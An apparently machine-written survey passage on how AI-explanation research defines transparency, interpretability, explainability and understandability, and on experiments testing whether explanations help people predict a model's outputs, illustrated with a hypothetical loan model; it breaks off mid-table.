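# Transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability of AI systems: how the terms differ and whether explanation helps people predict behaviour

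## The four terms and how prediction is tested

Transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability all describe people's access to how an AI system works. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers use all four terms, often without agreeing on how they differ. Many also expect an explanation of a system to help people predict what it will do. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict a system's outputs and counting how often they are right.

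### One loan model, four words

Suppose a bank uses a model that rejects every loan application with a "DTI" above 0.35 and approves the rest. DTI, or debt-to-income ratio, is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. An applicant who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,200 on existing debts has a ratio of 0.40, so the model rejects the application.

The bank might publish its rule that applications with a DTI above 0.35 fail. This is transparency, the disclosure of what a system is, knows, aims at or does. Readers may still misunderstand the rule. One reader may know what DTI means, while another takes it to mean total debt divided by yearly income and concludes that anyone with a mortgage will be rejected. Interpretability is how far a user can work out a meaning from what the bank has disclosed, so it differs between these two readers.

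Explainability means that the system provides reasons, causes or relations that clarify what the bank has disclosed. For example, it might send an automatic message with the refusal: "Your debt payments take 40% of your income, and the limit is 35%." Understandability is how well the user knows the system's elements and how they depend on one another. An applicant who knows this can tell that $1,200 of debt payments would lead to a refusal at an income of $3,000 but not at $4,000, because the effect of debt depends on income.

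These meanings come from *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021), which treats transparency and explainability as things a system does, and interpretability and understandability as matters of what the user knows. Other authors define the terms differently. Publishing a rule this short largely explains the decision. But if a model has learned thousands of numerical weights from past loans, the bank could publish every weight without helping the applicant understand the refusal.

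Predictability is how well a person can say what a system will do next or on a new input. If a friend earns $4,000 and pays $1,500 on debts, the applicant can work out a debt-to-income ratio of 0.375 and predict that the model will refuse the friend a loan. The prediction is correct if the model refuses, even if that is a bad decision because the friend would have repaid in full.

### How the words became tangled

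Early AI systems mostly ran on hand-written rules. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) gives the early example of MYCIN, a rule-based program to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. Such a program could print the chain of inferences behind its advice, but Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of inner workings often fell short of what users needed. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, to 2004. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, published that year, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso were concerned that users of military simulations and computer games could no longer follow what the simulated characters were doing.

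Machine learning made the difficulty widespread by replacing curated rules with models that a computer generates from data. People began calling these models black boxes. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, observes that the name is a little odd, because anyone with the file can inspect every bit of such a model, even though people don't understand what the bits mean.

In May 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a program to address this. Under its definition, explainable AI systems should explain their rationale, characterize their strengths and weaknesses, and, in the words of Gunning and Aha, "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future". The agency preferred "explainable" to names such as "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation.

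By 2019, researchers in machine learning, robotics, multi-agent systems and cognitive science were writing on the subject, but Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable Agents and Robots* that these researchers had no shared definitions. Attempts to clarify the terms could add to the confusion. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) objected to the "interchangeable misuse" of interpretability and explainability, but they described interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and, a few lines later, defined it as an ability to explain. Verhagen and colleagues collected published definitions and found that, for each of the four terms, at least one author had defined it as how understandable a system is to humans.

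Authors still use the terms inconsistently. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that authors frequently use transparency, interpretability and understandability as synonyms of explainability. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others ignore the difference. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) offers only a glossary of provisional definitions for its own use.

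### What an explanation can be about

Explaining the loan model means saying how its input led to its output. Researchers call this data-driven XAI. Goal-driven XAI explains the behaviour of agents and robots that pursue aims over time, usually by citing a goal or a belief. For example, a rescue robot heads for the kitchen because its sensors show two people trapped there. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that when a robot gives no reason for its behaviour, users attribute mental states to it and invent a reason, which may have nothing to do with the robot's internal workings.

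The prediction task differs too. With a classifier like the loan model, a person predicts one output for one input, while with an agent, they predict the next move in a situation that keeps changing, partly because of their own moves. A result about one kind of system is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*). A global explanation describes the patterns in a model's behaviour as a whole. Héder describes one way to get a global explanation, which is to build a simpler model that reproduces the original's behaviour, so that people can predict its response to imagined inputs. A local explanation may carry over to similar inputs, but there is no assurance that it applies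 to very different ones.

Three forms of explanation recur in the experiments:

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output, for instance a large negative score for debt payments and a small positive one for years in the same job. LIME, a widely used method, gets its scores by sampling inputs near the original and fitting a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on them.
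- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have flipped the output: with debt payments of $1,050 or less, the applicant would have got the loan.
- An explanation in words states reasons in ordinary sentences. Language models can write these about their own answers.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank's model has learned to refuse applicants mainly by postcode, while the message still gives debt as the reason. The message sounds reasonable, but when the applicant pays off the debts and applies again, the bank refuses again.

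The message was plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and attach it to a model. The generator will then produce similar explanations, with no guarantee that they are connected to the model's decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the training of language models also favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

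Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe the decision process that an explanation is supposed to match. Researchers therefore use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use prediction as a proxy in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, on the principle that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

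The proxy is imperfect in both directions. If heavily indebted applicants happen to live in the postcodes that the model penalizes, the false message about debt will still help people predict many refusals. A complete, faithful list of a model's weights may not help anyone predict its decisions, because people cannot use it.

### Two prediction tests

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks that most later experiments adapt. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change to produce a different output.

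Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task so that the experimenter alters the input and the person predicts the result. They preferred this because it scales better than asking participants to invent edits, and this version is now in general use. For example, a participant might see the application with $3,000 of income and $1,200 of debt payments, the refusal, and the explanation. The experimenter then raises the income to $3,600 and asks what the model will now decide. The ratio falls to 0.33, so the model approves. The explanation in a counterfactual simulation test need not be counterfactual; it can also be a feature attribution or a sentence.

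Simulatability is the share of a system's outputs that a predictor gets right. The predictor is a person or, in much recent work, a language model used in place of one.

### The gain from an explanation

To find out what the explanation contributed, researchers measure accuracy twice. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, the predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and then sees the same material with an explanation added. The gain is the difference:

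$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

If people predict 60% of the loan model's decisions without explanations and 68% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. That is realistic, since Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points for 18 language models explaining their own answers. A negative gain means the explanations misled people on balance.

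A gain near zero may mean that the explanations are useless or, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out, that accuracy was already high without them. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the largest gain possible. In the loan case, accuracy started at 60%, so the largest possible gain was 40 points, and the 8-point gain from the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. If accuracy had started at 90%, the same gain would have removed four fifths of the errors.

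The 68% score would mean little without the 60% baseline, which accounts for how well people can predict without an explanation. If a bank refuses 68% of applicants, anyone who answers "refuse" every time will score 68%. Common sense also helps, since most people would guess that low income and heavy debt count against an applicant.

How informative a test is also depends on the choice of test cases. Models are usually right, so a participant can score well by ignoring a loan model and judging for themselves who will repay. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect decisions of each type. In the counterfactual test, they also made half of the changed inputs keep the original output, so that always answering "same as before" would be right only half the time. Scores can also rise by chance on a second attempt, especially after a poor first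 one. They checked for this and found that the largest gains did not come from groups with unusually low starting scores.

### When the explanation contains the answer

If a forward test shows a participant an application together with the message "refused because debt payments take 40% of income", and then asks what the model decided, the participant can copy the answer from the message. Accuracy rises sharply, but the gain doesn't show whether the participant could predict the model's decision on the next application.

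Answer leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the output that the participant is supposed to predict. The leak can be indirect. LIME explanations, for example, come with the model's predicted probability, which almost reveals the output. Hase and Bansal identified three earlier studies that had tested people on the same items the explanations described. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal kept the explained items separate from the test items. Their counterfactual test avoids the simplest form of the problem because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output the participant already knows.

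Explanations in words usually leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a language model guess answers from explanations alone, and estimated that explanations written by humans leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. They did not count this as a fault, and it seems hard to give a good reason for a refusal without revealing that it was a refusal. To adjust for leakage, they sorted explanations into those that leak and those that do not, computed the gain in each group, and averaged the two gains with equal weight.

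Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy from 60% to 90%, while the other 100 raise it from 60% to 64%. The plain gain, averaged over all 1,000 explanations, is 27.4 points. The adjusted gain is the average of the two groups' gains, 30 and 4, which is 17 points. This is still much higher than the 4 points added by the explanations that do not leak the answer.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

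Most writing on explanation and prediction involves no such test. Conceptual analysis can show whether a set of definitions is consistent, and whether it makes predictability part of the meaning of "understandable" or links the two by a claim that could turn out false. Laws and standards show what their drafters require or recommend, but not whether the required disclosures work. Surveys and questionnaires record how people use the words and how well they feel they understand a system, but people who feel sure they understand it can still predict its behaviour badly. Theory can identify when an explanation would have to help people predict and when it could not.

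Experiments directly measure whether explanations improve prediction, but each kind has a limitation. Studies of people working alongside software agents come closest to real use, but a team may do better for reasons unrelated to prediction. Tests with classifiers isolate the gain in prediction better, though on small, artificial tasks. Experiments with language models allow thousands of trials. The predictor is often another model, so applying the results to people requires further evidence. Work on model internals tests whether researchers who can inspect a model's inner workings can forecast its behaviour. Even if they can, that would not show that a loan applicant could do the same from a message.

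## Conceptual analysis: how published taxonomies divide the terms

Machine learning papers often describe a model as interpretable without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the term covers several different ideas and proposed a way to separate them. Most later taxonomies build on that proposal or criticise it. According to Lipton, people ask for an interpretation when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about, such as whether a hiring model is ethical and legal. The kind of access they need depends on what they care about.

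### Open models and explained models

Lipton's main division is between transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works. It takes more than disclosure, because a person must be able to grasp the mechanism. Post-hoc interpretability concerns whatever else people can learn from a model after training, even if the mechanism stays obscure. Transparency comes in three kinds:

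- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, like a step in a decision tree that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. With a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

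Simulatability in this sense is a judgement about a model, whereas the experimental measure of the same name counts correct predictions. The two are closely related, because anyone who can carry out every step of a calculation can predict its result. By definition, then, people with access to a simulatable model can predict its output. Access to a decomposable model does not guarantee this, since a person may know what each of several hundred weights stands for and still not know what they add up to.

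Lipton rejects the common assumption that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a long rule list or a deep tree. A decision tree can also be large even though each prediction uses only a small part of it. A full tree that asks every applicant 12 yes-or-no questions has 8,191 nodes, but tracing one application takes 12 steps. Lipton therefore allows two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Parts of a model that look intuitive can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

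Post-hoc methods include written reasons, similar past cases and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton also puts people's accounts of their own decisions in this group, since the process people use to make a decision may differ from the one they use to explain it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a similar division to argue for interpretable models over explanations of black boxes. An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form, for example by using few variables or by making the output rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin offers no general definition of interpretability, because a restriction that helps in one field may be useless in another. An explanation, in Rudin's usage, is a second model that imitates a black box.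 If it imitated the black box perfectly, people could use it instead, so any explanation needed alongside the black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, which may be acceptable for forecasting the model's usual behaviour but not for a defendant whose case is in that 10%.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a black box that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the outputs by relying on race, which is not an input to the black box. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it analyzed COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica built a linear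 model that imitated COMPAS and wrongly inferred, in Rudin's view, that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The race-based model, like the false message about debt in the previous section, would still help people predict many outputs, but their predictions would be wrong for anyone whose age and record did not fit the correlation.

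Some explanations do not help with prediction. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same, so a person who saw only one of them could not tell which label the network had chosen.

Rudin's advice depends on interpretable models being accurate enough to use, and the evidence that they are comes mainly from data in tables. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries for those factors, more than half of the forms would contain an error. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brings large gains and that interpretability is harder to define. No rule list does what a large language model does, so developers of these systems do not have the choice Rudin describes.

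### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following one calculation from input to output is not enough to make a whole model transparent. A bewildering program may contain one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Nobody can follow every path, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. To tell how the program will treat an input nobody has tried, people need to know how its parts work together. Even this may not be enough, because the only way to learn the result of some computations is to run them.

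Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

People can have one form without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate, but they missed errors in the code until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the packages' results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the algorithm or the code.

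The loan model from the previous section can fail in the same way. Suppose a faulty data feed enters an applicant's yearly income of $36,000 as monthly income. With $1,200 of monthly debt payments, the recorded debt-to-income ratio is 0.03 instead of 0.40, and the model approves the loan. An applicant who understands the published rule perfectly will wrongly predict a refusal.

Creel concludes that a small neural network can be predictable without being functionally transparent. A person who has the input and the weights can trace each artificial neuron's response and so predict how the network will classify an image, but may still not understand why these weights classify images successfully.

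Creel considers only the opacity that affects skilled people, leaving out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training, so the scheme does not cover an applicant who cannot read a formula. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) works towards a fuller taxonomy of the sources of opacity, and suggests that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case.

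### Whether the words describe the system or the user

Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "transparency" both for properties of AI systems and for what humans are in a position to know. The other terms are ambiguous in the same way, and the taxonomies resolve the ambiguity differently.

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) sorts systems by what they offer a user. In an opaque system, the user cannot see how inputs lead to outputs, either because the owner keeps how it works secret or because the code gives no insight. In an interpretable system, the user can see, study and understand the mathematics. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, and the user works out how they connect the input to the output. A comprehensible system can still be opaque inside,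 in which case *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls it a "communicating black box".

Doran and colleagues compare comprehensible and interpretable systems to a doctor explaining a diagnosis. A comprehensible system is like a doctor describing a few high-level signs to a patient, while an interpretable system is like a doctor taking colleagues through the technical steps from symptoms and tests to diagnosis. In both cases, listeners have to put the explanation together themselves and may arrive at different ones. They therefore add the "truly explainable" system, which would use automated reasoning to produce a finished explanation. A language model's written account of its own answer might qualify, but only if it matches how the model reached the answer.

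*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) rejects the split between interpretable and comprehensible systems as unnecessary in practice. It argues that hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe a model, and that a measure of the explanation's accuracy already captures this limit. The objection is reasonable if researchers can measure that accuracy, but they have only imperfect proxies for it (see the previous section).

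Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one, which covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. They consider understandability the most essential concept, and call a model understandable if a person can grasp what it does without an explanation of its internal structure. This is almost the opposite of the Verhagen framework, where understandability requires knowledge of the system's elements.

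Their formal definition of explainability starts with "Given a certain audience", because the same details may be clear to one person and useless to another. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly argues that how well people understand the information a system conveys depends on their cognitive abilities and expertise.

Two taxonomies differ on which terms depend on the user. Ciatto and colleagues, as summarised in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022), define interpreting as assigning a subjective meaning to a model, object or variable, and explaining as manipulating symbols to produce something easier to interpret. If an engineer extracts a list of rules from a neural network, the list is the same for everyone, but its meaning depends on the reader. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) borrows this scheme but makes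 both terms depend on the audience. A system is interpretable to a person who can assign meaning to its components, and explainable to a person who can assign meaning to the reasons it produces.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, use the words nearly the other way round. For them, explainability is the user's understanding, while interpretability and transparency describe the agent's logic. They write:

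$$E = I(L(R \times F, T))$$

Here $L$ is the learning algorithm, trained on records $R$ with features $F$ to predict targets $T$. For a loan model, the records are past loans, the features are facts such as income, and the target is whether the borrower repaid. $I$ is an interpretation, a function that returns a representation of $L$'s logic. $E$ is the explanation, which they equate with what the user understands. They note that two users can get different values of $E$ from the same $I$, but the equation has no term for the user, so, read literally, it gives everyone the same $E$.

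Their remaining terms are more useful. An interpretation is explicit if its intended user easily understands it, and faithful if its logic resembles the algorithm's. Transparency requires both. A justification is an argument that a decision is right, and it need not be faithful.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, equates interpretability with explainability, defining both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Two ways to achieve this are to explain decisions and to design a system whose decisions are easier to understand. Miller does not count a display of the causal chain behind a decision as an explanation, because most lay people could not interpret it. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a bank refused a loan instead of approving it. Miller also cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's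 view that people look for explanations to form a stable model they can use for prediction and control. This does not show that a given explanation will help them predict.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply the term "interpretability" to explanations instead of systems. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, because someone can list the input values, the weights and the rule that selects the class with the highest probability, and deduce the classification from them. A larger network makes this list harder to understand, but the list is still an explanation. Interpreting an explanation means producing a more understandable one from it, for instance by narrowing it to a single patient. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also treats interpretability as a property of explanations.

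Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction artificial because computer scientists who work on interpretability usually want to understand an algorithm or a model, rather than interpret an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and define both through understanding. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* also defines transparency through understanding.

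In April 2021, Graziani and colleagues invited 18 experts to a public round table to try to settle the definitions. The resulting definitions draw on eight disciplines in the social and technical sciences. Interpretability means exposing and commenting on how a system produces its outputs, so that a person can understand the overall process. Explainability means showing which features or concepts the system used for particular predictions. A system is transparent if people know the role of its components and its overall behaviour, and can simulate them. This definition, like Lipton's simulatability, includes prediction.

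Graziani and colleagues also present 16 earlier sets of definitions side by side. Their inconsistent treatment of Lipton shows how hard these are to classify. They list him in one passage among authors who use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, and in another among those who clearly distinguish the two.

### Four points of comparison

| Taxonomy | Property of the system or state of the user? | Built in or added afterwards? | Disclosure or clarification? | Does it depend on the audience? |
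|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | System, though the test is what a person could follow | Transparency is built in; post-hoc interpretability comes afterwards | Transparency discloses the mechanism; post-hoc methods clarify outputs | Slightly, through what counts as "reasonable" time |
| Doran and colleagues | Both | Interpretability is built in; symbols come with the output | Mostly disclosure; "truly explainable" systems would clarify | Yes |
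| Rudin | System | Interpretability is built in; explanations come afterwards | Interpretable models disclose their own workings; explanations summarize outputs | On the field of use more than the person |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | System for interpretability and explainability; both for understandability | Interpretability is built in; explainability usually comes afterwards | Explainability clarifies | Yes, by definition |
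| Ciatto and colleagues | User for interpretation; system for explanation | Either | Transparency discloses; explanation clarifies | Interpretation does |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | User for explainability; system for interpretability and transparency | Either | Transparency needs both | Explainability does |
| Creel | What people know about the system | Either | Disclosure that skilled people can follow | No, it assumes experts |
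| Miller | User | Either | Clarification | Yes |
| Graziani and colleagues | System, though the test is what a person can understand | Either | Transparency discloses; interpretability and explainability clarify | Slightly |

Most of these authors accept that something depends on the user, but they disagree about what to call it. Ciatto and colleagues call it interpretability, Rosenfeld and Richardson call it explainability, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it understandability. The Verhagen framework uses both interpretability and understandability.

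The distinction between models that people can follow directly and models that need an explanation afterwards is more consistent across taxonomies. Lipton, Rudin, and Barredo Arrieta et al. all draw it, but Lipton counts explaining a model afterwards as a form of interpretability, while Rudin reserves that word for models that need no separate explanation.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* notes that some authors use "transparency" narrowly, to mean being able to see part of a system's inner state, while others use it broadly, to include both interpretability and explainability.

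### Three loan models under four taxonomies

Suppose the bank is choosing between three models. The first is a decision tree with five nodes. It refuses anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 0.35, then refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and approves the rest. The second is a linear model with 500 features, many of them engineered, such as the average balance over 90 days divided by the number of accounts. It multiplies each feature by a weight and approves the loan if the total is above zero. The third is a large neural network that comes with a feature attribution.

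| Taxonomy | Five-node tree | Linear model with 500 features | Neural network with feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Simulatable and decomposable | Algorithmically transparent, but hard to simulate or decompose | Post-hoc interpretability only |
| Doran and colleagues | Interpretable | Interpretable | Comprehensible, but opaque inside |
| Rudin | Interpretable | Borderline: simple in form, but far from sparse | Black box with a summary of its predictions |
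| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Transparent | Faithful, but not explicit enough to be transparent to most users | Interpretable, but not transparent |

The taxonomies agree only about the tree. An applicant can predict its decision on any new application by answering at most two questions.

Doran and colleagues count the linear model as interpretable because a user can compare the weights and see which features matter most. To predict its output exactly, a person would have to do 500 multiplications and 499 additions, then compare the total with zero. At five seconds per step, this takes about 83 minutes. Lipton's test gives no definite answer here, because whether that is a "reasonable" time is a matter of opinion. Using only the features with the largest weights can give the wrong prediction. If the ten most important features add 2 to the total and each of the other 490 subtracts 0.005, the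 total is −0.45 and the model refuses the loan. The model also lacks decomposability, because many of the features mean little to an applicant.

The labels conflict most over the neural network. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call it interpretable because they count feature analysis as a method of interpretation. Rudin's definition would exclude it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call it explainable but not interpretable, because they treat interpretability as a result of a model's design. If a regulator required the bank to use an "interpretable" model, this network could pass or fail depending on which definition the regulator used.

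The labels are also a poor guide to predictability. Doran and colleagues put the tree and the linear model in the same class, although an applicant can predict the tree's decision at a glance but needs a computer to predict the linear model's. The attribution for the network shows which features mattered for one application. To predict the decision on another, the applicant must assume that the same features matter there, but Lipton warns that a saliency map can change a great deal when a single pixel moves.

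### Taxonomies in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not standardised the terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined. It separates intrinsic interpretability from post-hoc explainability, much as Rudin does, and then sorts the intrinsically interpretable models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. However, it uses "algorithmic transparency" differently from Lipton. He applied the term to the training procedure, whereas here it means that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny.

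*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) already defined algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand how a model produces its output. A model that copies the class of the most similar past case qualifies because its procedure is clear. Creel traces the ambiguity to the two algorithms involved in a machine-learning system, one that guides the learning and one that results from it.

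The new meaning can change whether a system counts as transparent. Lipton says deep networks lack algorithmic transparency because researchers cannot guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. Under the 2026 wording, a network with published weights seems to qualify because anyone can inspect the whole calculation, even if nobody understands it.

The inconsistent usage that Zhong found in 2026 is another sign that the terms are not converging. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes classifying explanations instead by which part of machine learning they explain and which part they use to explain it. For the loan model, someone might use the training data to explain a single refusal, or the weights to explain why the model makes more mistakes with young applicants. These descriptions are clear whether or not anyone calls the result interpretability.

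### Whether anyone needs these concepts

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the search for definitions is largely a distraction. Krishnan first claims that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property captures the concept. A researcher who proposes to measure interpretability by the number of variables in a model, for example, has no precise concept to compare the measure with.

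Krishnan's second claim is that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and can often achieve that purpose by other means. A bank worried about discrimination could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions, without interpreting the model. Researchers overlook such solutions when they treat interpretability as the problem instead of as one possible solution. Krishnan recommends that they discuss these purposes directly.

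Erasmus and colleagues find it plausible that other solutions exist, but reply that this is no reason to give up on defining interpretability, especially when people keep confusing it with other concepts. Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" because interpretability may be valuable in itself and may, like money, be useful for many purposes at once. The comparison with money partly answers Krishnan, because a general-purpose tool can be worth having even when each job also has a special one. But this holds only if interpretability does serve these purposes, which definitions alone cannot establish.

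The disagreements over the three loan models support Krishnan's first claim, at least for the words in general use. Lipton had already suggested that authors address the problem by choosing a specific definition each time, and that those who offer post-hoc interpretations state a clear objective and show evidence that they achieve it. If the objective is to help people predict a model's outputs, researchers can follow both Lipton's advice and Krishnan's by testing whether the information they provide improves those predictions, whatever they call that information.

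Other philosophers argue that people can responsibly rely on a model that nobody can explain. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews several of these arguments. One, by the philosopher London, compares models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, so evidence that a model works should be enough to justify relying on it. Buijsman replies that those doctors could still give reasons for prescribing aspirin, such as its success with similar patients. A model that makes or supports a diagnosis is more like the doctor's decision than the drug.

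Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation tool may itself be opaque or may describe the model wrongly, so people would need another tool to check it, and so on without end. Buijsman answers that some tools, such as those that give counterfactual explanations, correctly describe part of a model's behaviour even though they leave its workings obscure. If the bank tells an applicant that debt payments of $1,050 would have led to approval, it can check this by rerunning the model with that figure.

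## The Verhagen framework, which relates all four terms

Lipton and Krishnan both wanted researchers to state what an interpretation is for. Verhagen and colleagues partly did this in 2021. They gave each of the four terms its own meaning, connected the information a system gives people to what people can then do, and listed four claims that experiments could test. Two of these claims imply that explanations let people predict a system's behaviour but that disclosure alone does not.

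The framework concerns goal-driven XAI, and its examples come from people working with a robot or software agent to find victims after a disaster.

### Disclosing and clarifying

In the main example, a robot and a human teammate are searching a collapsed house. If the robot says nothing, the teammate cannot tell what it has decided or why. When it says they should search the kitchen, it discloses a decision, which is transparency. The teammate may guess that it has noticed something urgent there. When the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, the teammate no longer has to guess, because the robot has connected its decision to a perception, which is explainability.

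Transparency means answering "what" questions, while explainability means answering "how" and "why" questions. Both can cover a system's "functional elements", such as its goals, beliefs, decisions and actions, and its "outward elements", such as its intended users and the reasons for its design. For example, the robot might disclose that its developers designed it to work with trained firefighters, and explain that humans and robots can make up for each other's limitations.

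Verhagen and colleagues call transparency and explainability active, because the system does something to increase the user's knowledge, and objective, because what the system does is independent of the user's perceptions and state of mind. They call interpretability and understandability passive and subjective, because these terms describe what the user knows, which depends partly on the user's background. Designers can therefore change transparency and explainability directly, but they have to measure interpretability and understandability in people.

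| | What the system does | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | Transparency: the robot announces that they should search the kitchen | Interpretability: the teammate works out what this might mean |
| Facts with causes and relations | Explainability: the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people there | Understandability: the teammate knows that the sensor readings led to the decision |

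Interpretability and understandability differ mainly in how much effort they require from the user. Users given only facts have to infer the connections between them, and they may infer different ones. If the robot says only that it will save all children first, a teammate might conclude that it believes there are many children and few adults in the area. If it adds that children are the most vulnerable, the teammate knows the actual reason.

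### Three classes of system

The framework sorts systems into three classes: incomprehensible, interpretable and understandable. An incomprehensible system neither discloses nor clarifies its elements, so users can't interpret or understand it. Transparency can make it interpretable, and explainability can then make it understandable. In this framework, understanding a system includes interpreting it, whereas Doran and colleagues treat interpretable and comprehensible systems as separate kinds.

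A system's class depends on the user as well as the system. A robot that reports everything in Dutch is incomprehensible to a teammate who reads only English. A system can also belong to different classes in different respects, for instance if the robot explains why it chose the kitchen but never mentions its overall goal. The framework sets no threshold for how much a system must disclose or clarify to move up a class.

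Verhagen and colleagues make understandability the main goal for designers because they expect it to improve teamwork, but they don't recommend constant explanation. A rescue drone might disclose information without explaining it when its operator is busy or short of time, and add explanations when there is less pressure or the operator has an imprecise idea of how the drone works.

### Six things a user may be able to do

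An extended version of the framework adds six properties, each describing something users can do once they can interpret or understand the system. The last column of the table completes a sample questionnaire item that begins "I feel like I can".

| Property | What the user can do | Kitchen example | "I feel like I can ..." |
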